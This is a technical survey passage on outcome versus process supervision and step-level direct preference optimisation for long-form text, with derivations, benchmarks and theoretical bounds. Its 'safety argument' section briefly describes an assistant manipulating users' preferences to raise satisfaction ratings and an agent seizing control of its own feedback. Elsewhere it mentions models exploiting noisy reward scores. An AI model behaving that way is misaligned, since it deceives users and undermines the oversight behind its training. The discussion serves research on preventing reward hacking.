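# Process and outcome supervision for long-form text generation: stepwise preference pairs and step-level direct preference optimisation

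## Outcome supervision, process supervision and preference training

In long-form generation, a language model responds to a single request with a text of several thousand words, such as a report, story or manual. Developers usually train a model for this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In the second, it writes its own texts and learns from feedback on them. The feedback can come from people or from a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. Outcome supervision gives feedback once, on the finished text, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step.

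Suppose a town council asks for a 4,000-word report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, in eight parts of about 500 words each. The parts are a summary, the present fleet, vehicles, charging, costs, air quality, risks and a recommendation. With outcome supervision, a judge reads the whole report and gives one verdict, say 7 out of 10. With process supervision, the judge gives eight verdicts, one for each part. It rates part five, on costs, as a continuation of the prefix, which is the council's request and parts one to four. Each part is then a step, a consecutive piece of the output with its own verdict.

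The verdict can be a preference instead of a score. A preference pair consists of two candidate texts for the same context, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Two complete bus reports make a pair for outcome supervision. Two versions of part five that follow the same four parts make a stepwise preference pair, and a preference between them is process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) formalises the distinction between outcome and process supervision. If the steps of a text earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_H$, a process-supervised dataset records every $r_h$, while an outcome-supervised dataset records only the total $R = \sum_h r_h$. A preference between two whole texts gives even less information, since it shows only which total is probably higher.

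### Origins in mathematical reasoning

The terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" come from research on mathematical problem-solving. They had circulated in blog posts before *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison. The DeepMind team used a base model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. For outcome supervision, the team had the model produce many solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right number, regardless of the working. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

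The team also trained reward models, which predict how good a solution is, and used them to pick the best of 96 samples. One kind learned only from whether the final answer was right. The other learned from human annotators, who marked the first serious mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. The comparison used final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a wrong step.

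| Training | How the team picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: right final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process: imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome: right final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process: imitation of human steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
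| Process: imitation of human steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome and process supervision produced nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for process supervision. The two differed more in the quality of their reasoning. In one solution, the model reached the correct number of face masks through a step saying that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". Raters often disagreed about such steps. The 19.8% reasoning error rate falls to 7.9% if both raters had to object and rises to 31.7% if one objection was enough, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

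Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The model had apparently learned to recognise sound steps because that was easier than working out the answer. They warned against generalising from this result, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

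Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, revisited the question at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and far more labels. Their annotators rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team released the ratings as PRM800K. The experiment tested only reward models. A fixed model generated many solutions to each problem, a reward model chose one, and the score was the share of chosen solutions with the right answer. The reward model trained on steps scored 78.2% on 500 test problems, while the one trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent science exams and mathematics competitions, which the models could not have seen in training, the scores were 72.9% for steps, 63.8% for final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

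The two training sets differed in size and content as well as in label type. The outcome set was ten times larger, and the process set consisted largely of wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they used their best reward model, instead of human annotators, to label the same solutions both ways. Process supervision performed better at every quantity of data. They explained this by credit assignment, the task of working out which parts of an output caused its score. Step labels show where a mistake is, whereas a label on a finished solution shows only that there is one. They attributed the nearly equal results in the earlier study to its small amount of process data.

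Later work suggests that the advantage of process supervision depends on how the reward is used. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that step-level reward models often do better at choosing among candidate solutions or guiding a search. Outcome rewards can work better when a model trains continuously against the reward, partly because models learn to exploit noisy step scores.

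Jia and colleagues prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the situations the trained model will meet. The guarantee is strong when many different sequences pass through the same situation, but this seldom happens in text. If the situation is the whole prefix, exactly one sequence leads to it, so the data must cover entire texts, which is the demanding condition the theorem was meant to relax.

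### The safety argument

Both teams also cared about steps because a model rewarded for outcomes learns whatever scores well on the measure in use, including strategies that people would reject if they inspected them. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which could improve its ratings by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action when it is taken, the action receives no reward for changing users' preferences later, so training does not encourage the nudging. The same reasoning applies to an agent that takes control of its own feedback.

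Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and that such reasoning is easier to inspect. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax. In their experiments the tax was negative, because process supervision, which they considered safer, was also more accurate.

Neither team tested the argument about manipulation, which is hard to test with school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of supervision to differ more outside mathematics, where a model can raise its rating by behaving badly. They also caution that the steps a model writes down may not be the computation that produced its answer.

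### When the steps are the product

The steps in a mathematics problem lead to an answer, which anyone with the answer key can check without reading the steps. The bus report has no answer separate from its eight parts, which are what the council receives. A judge that rates part five is rating 500 words of the finished report, much as it would rate a short memo on costs, so this resembles outcome supervision of smaller pieces. Trace error has no counterpart here, because there is no final answer that could be correct despite faulty passages.

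*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the vocabulary of outcome and process supervision from the mathematical work to long-form writing. A tree search proposes passages of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and a judge scores them. The usage is defensible because the judge reads each passage with the text before it, so it can lower the score if the budget in part five covers 80 buses but part two listed only 60. Some of the argument about manipulation also applies. If each passage is rewarded at once, the model gets no extra reward for planting a sentence in part two that makes the judge lenient in part eight, as long as later scores do not affect the score for part two.

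Ratings of finished passages can locate a weak section on costs, but they do not show how the model reached its result, such as whether it looked for a battery price or invented one. Supervising plans and revisions is closer to the original sense of process supervision. An outline for the bus report can be good or bad regardless of the prose, and a poor outline can still lead to a decent report, just as bad working can lead to a right answer. If passage-level feedback produced better essays, that would support the claim that finer feedback helps, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model reasons in ways that people endorse.

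### Direct preference optimisation

Developers long trained language models on preference pairs in two steps. They first fitted a reward model to the preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce texts with high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to optimise the same objective with a single loss function on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, trains the language model without a separate reward model.

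The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. It assigns every text $y$ written for a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and lets the probability of preferring the chosen text $y_w$ to the rejected text $y_l$ depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

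Next comes the aim of training. The model $\pi$ should produce texts with high reward without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. This problem has an exact solution:

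$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards texts with high reward. The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over all possible texts, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

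Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both texts in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

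The loss compares the implicit rewards of the two texts. The implicit reward of a text is $\beta$ times the gap between its two log-probabilities, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, which is positive when the model is more likely than the reference model to write the text and negative when it is less likely.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen text by 5 and lowers that of the rejected text by 5. The margin is then 1 and the loss is about 0.31. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which falls from 0.50 to 0.27 in this example. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight.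 Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

They tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single queries, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of these tasks was long-form writing, but the derivation doesn't fix the length of $x$ or $y$. In whole-response DPO, $x$ is the council's request and $y$ is a complete report. In step-level DPO, $x$ is a prefix and $y$ is the next step.

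### Long outputs from 2024 to 2026

The first obstacle to generating long texts was that models stopped early. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words and found that the outputs of all eight levelled off at about 2,000 words, although such models could read 100,000 tokens. They traced this limit to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned one model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, its longest outputs were roughly 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively.

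Bai and colleagues' remedy was to train on longer examples. Their AgentWrite pipeline had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs in order, with the earlier paragraphs included in its input. They mixed 6,000 of these texts, each 2,000 to 32,000 words long, with 180,000 ordinary chat examples, and fine-tuned two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on the mixture. They averaged the training loss over tokens, because averaging over texts would have given each token of a long text less influence. The resulting LongWriter models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single response.

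The 9-billion-parameter model was then trained with DPO on whole responses. It produced four texts for each long writing instruction. The text with the highest combined score for quality and length was the chosen response, and one picked at random from the other three was the rejected response. Training ran for 250 steps on about 4,000 of these pairs and 50,000 general chat pairs, and both length and quality improved.

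In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) considered DPO infeasible for texts thousands of words long, because annotators struggled to weigh faithfulness, coherence and informativeness at that length and the language-model judges of the time were unreliable. Their dataset starts from 20,000 human-written texts of 2,000 to 5,000 words. For each text, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction that could have produced it, with about ten constraints, and then corrupted the instruction so that the text no longer satisfied it. The training method, I-ORPO, makes the text more probable under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one.

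Suri pairs two instructions with one response. Training this way raised the average output of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from about 1,100 tokens to 5,100. Supervised fine-tuning on the same texts reached 4,800, so nearly all of the added length came from the examples and very little from the contrast between instructions. Ping and colleagues later describe both LongWriter and Suri as training on complete chosen and rejected responses, which is correct only for LongWriter.

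*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of synthetic or annotated examples, with reward models for length, writing quality and format. Most models still missed long targets, however. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words. When the request named an exact length, 23 scored below 60 out of 100 for matching it.

The 2,000-word ceiling no longer applies to the strongest models. When Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words in *Lost in Stories*, GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while the older GPT-4o averaged 1,241. Length control remains uneven. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) requested 10,000 words in a single call, and 74% of first attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of that target, compared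 with 21% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some models now also exceed length limits. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning with a 3,000-word cap, Claude Opus 5 exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Now that models can produce long texts, consistency has become the harder problem. Li and colleagues found that contradictions accumulate roughly in proportion to length. Wan and Chen reach 100,000 words by having a model write chapter by chapter while it keeps a record of characters, events and unresolved promises. Their method involves no training.

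Small open models have trouble writing at length, which matters here because *LongDPO* starts from two LongWriter models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter LongWriter the same 100-section writing task five times, with a target of 20,000 words. It averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866, and the failures were mostly early stops and repetitive loops. Every model they tested, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, failed on requests for more than 50 sections. They then intervened during generation, blocking the end-of-text token until the last section and raising the probability of the next heading once a section was long enough. Without further training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had averaged 445 words on the 100-section task wrote 15,651.

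## Why one verdict on a long text is a weak training signal

Suppose a judge prefers one complete bus report, A, to another, B. A has better sections on costs and risks, but B has the better section on charging. The preference doesn't record this difference, so whole-response DPO trains the model towards all of A and away from all of B, including their sections on charging.

### One weight for every token

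A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. With that sum written out, the DPO update that Rafailov and colleagues derived becomes, for a single pair,

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\lambda\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,j} \mid x, y_{l,<j})\Big]$$

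where $\lambda = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is the pair's weight, a single number. Every token of A has the coefficient $+\beta\lambda$ and every token of B has $-\beta\lambda$. Training therefore pushes up A's poor part on charging and pushes down B's good one, with the same coefficient as for the parts that decided the verdict.

Tokens with equal coefficients can still contribute unequally to the update. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has size $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The size is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 99% and 1.6 for one at 20%, so most of the update comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. But low probability is a poor guide to quality, since a correct figure for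 charging capacity can be as unlikely as an invented one.

Where two responses contain the same tokens after the same prefix, the corresponding terms in the two sums cancel. Two separately written reports usually diverge within a sentence, and from then on no terms cancel exactly, even if both reports contain the same facts. The loss also depends on the two reports' log-probabilities only through their difference, so training can improve the loss while making the preferred report less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred report A falls by 5 while that of B falls by 15, the loss is the same as if A had risen by 5 and B had fallen by 5.

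Dutulescu and colleagues tried to protect the good tokens in rejected responses. They compared each rejected token's gradient with the gradients of chosen responses and reduced the penalty where the two pointed the same way, because penalising those tokens would undo some of what the model learns from the chosen responses. On a 7-billion-parameter model and about 209,000 preference pairs, their method scored an average of 0.97 points above standard DPO across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The advantage grew when they lowered $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model. Standard DPO deteriorated sharply, while their version kept improving.

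This suggests that the uniform penalty does some harm, but the average gain is small and the pairs were short, at most 2,048 tokens each. The formula also keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas standard DPO uses 1. This reduces the overall penalty on rejected text, which may account for part of the improvement.

### How often the verdict fits a given part

A wrong update from one pair matters less if other pairs correct it. Good parts on charging should appear somewhat more often in chosen reports than in rejected ones, so over many pairs the updates should favour good parts on average. How strongly they do so depends on the number of parts in each report.

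The following is an illustration with made-up assumptions, not a measurement. Two texts each have $T$ segments. The difference in quality between the two versions of segment $t$ is $d_t$, and these differences are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The judge makes no mistakes and prefers the text with the higher total, so the verdict is the sign of $D = d_1 + \dots + d_T$. The correlation between $D$ and any one $d_t$ is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ and mean zero have the same sign with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives

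$$P(\text{the verdict agrees with segment } t) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(1/\sqrt{T})}{\pi}$$

| Segments | Correlation with the total | Agreement with a given segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 53% |

For the eight-part bus report, the verdict is correct for about five parts and wrong for three, while coin tosses would be correct for four on average. The share of parts for which the verdict is correct exceeds 50% by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of parts. The number of pairs needed to detect this excess grows as the inverse of its square, so a text with 16 parts needs about four times as many pairs as a text with four.

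The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A writer who is careful when writing about costs is probably careful when writing about charging too. If the differences have a correlation of 0.3 between segments, the verdict's agreement with individual segments in a 16-segment text rises from 58% to 70%. At a correlation of 1, the verdict fits every segment. Whole-text verdicts are least informative about texts with both strong and weak parts.

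### Rewards from the other segments

The same dilution appears in reinforcement learning. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, analyse it for reports written one paragraph or section at a time. They begin with the policy gradient, an update rule under which the model writes a text, receives a reward and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to the reward. Let $s_t$ be the prefix, $a_t$ the segment that follows it and $r_t$ that segment's reward. If the reward for the document is the sum of the segment rewards, the update for segment $t$ is

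$$\hat g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(r_t + R_{-t}\big), \qquad R_{-t} = \sum_{k \neq t} r_k$$

Xu and colleagues call $R_{-t}$ cross-segment interference. Suppose each of the eight parts of the bus report earns 6 points on average, for an average total of 48. In one report, part five earns 4 and the other seven together earn 50. The total is 54, which is 6 above average. Most methods subtract the average from the total, so training makes the weak part five more likely. Training on part five's reward alone, which is 2 below average, would make it less likely. Xu and colleagues' method does this by replacing $r_t + R_{-t}$ with $r_t$.

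They also calculate how the variance of the total grows. If every segment reward has variance $\sigma_r^2$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(r_t) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)$$

This variance is $T\sigma_r^2$ if the rewards are uncorrelated and about $T^2\sigma_r^2$ if they are almost perfectly correlated. In the uncorrelated case, segment $t$'s own reward contributes $1/T$ of the variance in the signal used to train it. This fraction is the square of the correlation in the illustration above, so both calculations describe the same loss of information.

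When paragraph scores rise and fall together, a whole-text reward becomes larger and more variable, but also more informative about each paragraph. If all eight paragraphs always earned the same reward, the total would be eight times the reward of any one of them, and dividing by eight would recover it exactly. Xu and colleagues treat the quadratic case as the worse one, because paragraph scores are often correlated and the noise then grows fastest. But their training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the total, which removes the difference in scale.

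### Early parts that help later ones

Whether it is right to discard $R_{-t}$ depends on which rewards it contains. The rewards for earlier segments are already fixed when the model writes segment $t$. For any earlier segment $k$, the average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\big] = r_k \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

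because the probabilities of all possible next segments add up to one, whatever the parameters. Earlier rewards push the update up in some samples and down in others, and the pushes average out. Removing them eliminates noise and loses nothing. It also removes half the interference: in an eight-part report, a part's update contains seven other rewards on average with the full total, but only 3.5 when earlier ones are left out. This already requires a score for each segment, since a single score for the document does not separate earlier rewards from later ones.

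An early passage does affect later rewards, because it shapes what the model writes next. Suppose the model writes two versions of part two of the bus report, which covers the present fleet. A lively account of life at the depot scores 8, and a dry table of 60 buses with their ages, routes and daily mileage scores 7. After the lively version, the six remaining parts score 6 each, because the model has no figures for estimating charging needs and costs. After the table, they score 7 each. The total from part two onwards is therefore 44 with the lively version and 49 with the table, but a model trained only on the reward for part two learns to write the lively version.

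*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximising step rewards is sure to produce the best outcome only if every choice that is best by the step rewards is also best for the expected final result. Rewards for the local quality of a step can violate this condition. One remedy, potential-based shaping, rewards each step by the change in some measure of progress. These changes add up to the measure's final value minus its starting value, so with a suitable measure they do not alter which complete text is best. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for advantage functions, which measure how much a step changes the expected final score.

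Xu and colleagues reply that the local reward can reflect connections between segments, because it includes a score for coherence with the prefix. That score covers only connections to earlier text, so it gives part two no credit for figures that part five will need. It can also penalise the wrong part. If part two lists 60 buses by mistake and part five correctly budgets for 80, part five loses points for the contradiction.

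Xu and colleagues also argue that cross-segment interference is a structural fault, separate from variance, because it remains in every update however many texts the model samples. Their derivation does not support that distinction. When the update is averaged over enough samples, the contribution of earlier rewards tends to zero, and what remains of the later rewards is the segment's real effect on the rest of the text. With limited samples, leaving out later rewards can still help, because it greatly reduces noise, although the update then ignores some of that effect. Whether segment rewards work better than document rewards therefore has to be tested by experiment, and Xu and colleagues do report better results from segment rewards.

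### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for outcome supervision. They argue that many total scores together contain much more information about the steps than any single total does, and that a suitable procedure can extract it.

Suppose two openings and two endings make four texts, each scored only as a whole. With the first opening, the text scores 12 with the first ending and 14 with the second. With the second opening, the scores are 9 and 11. We can infer that the first opening is worth 3 more than the second, and the second ending 2 more than the first, because each ending has the same value after either opening.

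The general procedure fits a reward function $\hat r$ for single steps, choosing the one whose sums come closest to the observed totals. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and applies any learning method designed for process supervision. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a model $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the estimate of it from the fitted rewards. With $n$ scored texts of $T$ steps, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

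$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the model that wrote the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the behaviour of $\pi$. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. If the number of steps doubles, the bound requires eight times as many texts to keep the error fixed. This growth is steep but polynomial, whereas many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

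The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward might be 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for the next and still match the total. A new model that took the first step without the second would then score too high. Jia and colleagues show that this cannot happen on a large scale in situations that appear often in the data. The data pair many different beginnings and endings around each of these situations, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

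They therefore argue that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the learning algorithms, not from a lack of information in the data. Xu and colleagues answer that the two kinds of supervision may share the same optimum with unlimited data but behave differently under a finite budget. That is only a partial answer, because the bound above applies to finite data. A better answer is that the usual policy gradient never fits segment rewards to totals. It multiplies each segment's gradient by the total reward and relies on averaging to remove the effect of the other segments' rewards.

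The result also extends to preferences and to DPO itself. Let $\mathcal{J}_\beta$ be the objective that DPO optimises, expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the best model $\pi^*_\beta$ is among the candidates $\Pi$, the model $\hat\pi$ that DPO finds from $n$ pairs satisfies

$$\mathcal{J}_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - \mathcal{J}_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim T^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

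where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The bound also assumes that no candidate changes the log-probability of any text by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model: when one text is far better than another, the judge nearly always prefers it, and the preference then reveals little about the size of the gap. If $V_{\max}$ is 1, the factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$ is about 7. But if each of eight parts can add up to 1 point, $V_{\max}$ is 8 and the factor is almost 9 million. The guarantee for DPO is polynomial in the number of steps only if the range of the total reward stays fixed as texts get longer.

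### Coverage when the state is the whole prefix

Both bounds depend on the coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$. If $d^\pi$ denotes the probability of an event when model $\pi$ is acting, there are two ways to measure coverage:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}} = \max_t \sup_{s_t,a_t} \frac{d^\pi(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(s_t,a_t)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}} = \sup_{y} \frac{d^\pi(y)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(y)}$$

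The state-action coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, compares how often the two models take a given step from a given situation. The trajectory coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, compares how often they produce an entire sequence. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ and can be exponentially smaller.

Consider a robot that makes ten moves on a grid, each either right or up. The data come from robots that toss a coin for every move, while a new robot alternates between right and up. The new robot's route has probability 1/1,024 in the data, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is 1,024. But many other routes pass through the squares it visits, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is only about 8. The theorem of Jia and colleagues is valuable because it depends on the smaller number.

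This advantage disappears for text if the state is the whole prefix. The last state and action then make up the complete text, so $d^\pi(s_T,a_T) = d^\pi(y)$ and the two coefficients are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level DPO and expect their sharper bound to help mainly in areas such as robotics.

If training makes each token of a 5,000-token report 1% more probable, the whole report becomes about $4 \times 10^{21}$ times more probable. DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model limits this increase. Under the optimal model, no text can be more than $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model, which is about 22,000 times for $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. But if longer texts can earn larger total rewards, $V_{\max}$ grows with length, and the limit grows exponentially with $V_{\max}$.

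Outcome supervision is still no worse than process supervision up to polynomial factors, as the theorem states, because the worst-case guarantees for both depend on the same coefficient. But with a coefficient this large, neither guarantee usefully limits the error from a few thousand pairs, so the theorem is little help in choosing between the two for long texts.

A shorter description of the state could restore the advantage. The quality of the part on costs depends mostly on the number of buses, their price and the charging plan, and much less on how earlier parts were worded. If a brief record of such facts were enough to predict everything that follows, many different reports would share the same record and the data could cover it. But repetition, tone and transitions depend on the actual wording, so for prose such a record can only approximate the state.

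### Lower bounds for outcome feedback

An upper bound shows how much data is enough. Later papers have looked for lower bounds, which show the minimum amount of data any method needs.

When step rewards add up to a text's total reward, seeing only the total moderately increases the amount of data needed. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning from totals takes on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ texts of $T$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best model, when each step earns between 0 and 1 and coverage is good. They also give a method that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for step rewards is $T^3/\varepsilon^2$, so outcome supervision adds one factor of $T$. Their hard case is a series of two-way choices with no randomness in what follows, so the extra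 factor comes from compressing $T$ rewards into one number. Learning from preferences between whole texts has the same dependence on $T$, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

This agrees with the illustration, in which the number of pairs also grew in proportion to $T$. On these figures, outcome supervision needs eight times as many eight-part reports as process supervision, but only one verdict per report instead of eight. Process supervision therefore needs about the same number of verdicts, but the model has to write fewer reports.

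If a text succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number of texts needed for training can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ren and Xie prove that a learner given only success or failure for each text may need more than $2^{T-2}$ texts of $T$ steps to get reasonably close to the best model, even with good coverage. That is 64 texts for eight steps, 16,384 for 16 and about 268 million for 30. A judge who rejects any report with a serious error gives this kind of feedback, while one who awards 7 out of 10 gives partial credit, which avoids the most extreme data requirements. The model's starting level also matters. If it gets each part right half the time, only 0.4% of eight-part reports succeed, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. At 90% per part, 43% succeed.

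Adding up step rewards does not fully solve this problem. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but all 100 steps are correct only 37% of the time. A model trained on the sum can therefore earn a nearly perfect score while most of its outputs contain an error.

Outcome feedback can make learning much harder even when a task is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that collect their own data as they learn. When good coverage is possible, outcome feedback again increases the data needed by only about a factor of $T$. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while one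 that sees only the total needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in $d$.

Emadi derives a more pessimistic result, in which the signal from an early step fades exponentially with its distance from the end. If every later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step, at most $\eta^{T-t}$ of it remains after $T-t$ further steps, and the number of outcomes needed to detect it grows as $(1/\eta)^{T-t}$. In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to 110 steps before the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only up to 32 steps before the end if $\eta$ is 0.7.

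This describes a production line or a calculation better than a report. Emadi assumes that the outcome depends only on the last state, after later steps have blurred what came before. A judge who reads the bus report can still see part two in full, whereas an inspector who tests a finished chip cannot see what happened at stage two. The judge's verdict also depends on the seven other parts, so the signal about part two is diluted in proportion to $T$ but does not fade exponentially.

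In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims an intermediate gap for models that learn to check reasoning. Learning from final answers is said to take about $n/\log n$ times as many examples as learning from labelled steps, where $n$ is now the number of steps. For mathematics solutions averaging 14 steps, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, and Guo measured 4.8. The measurement is more useful than the theorem, because the theorem's two error bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor and a ratio of $n/\log n$ does not follow from them.

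Outcome training can teach a model about steps without any step labels, as Uesato and colleagues found with their reward model for school mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains when to expect this. If the correctness of the steps almost determines the outcome, a model that predicts outcomes accurately must have learned something about the steps. This doesn't follow when the connection is loose. The score for a bus report, for example, depends partly on its structure, length and the judge's taste, so a model could predict a 7 fairly well without detecting that the battery price is wrong.

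## Dividing a text into steps and judging it before it is finished

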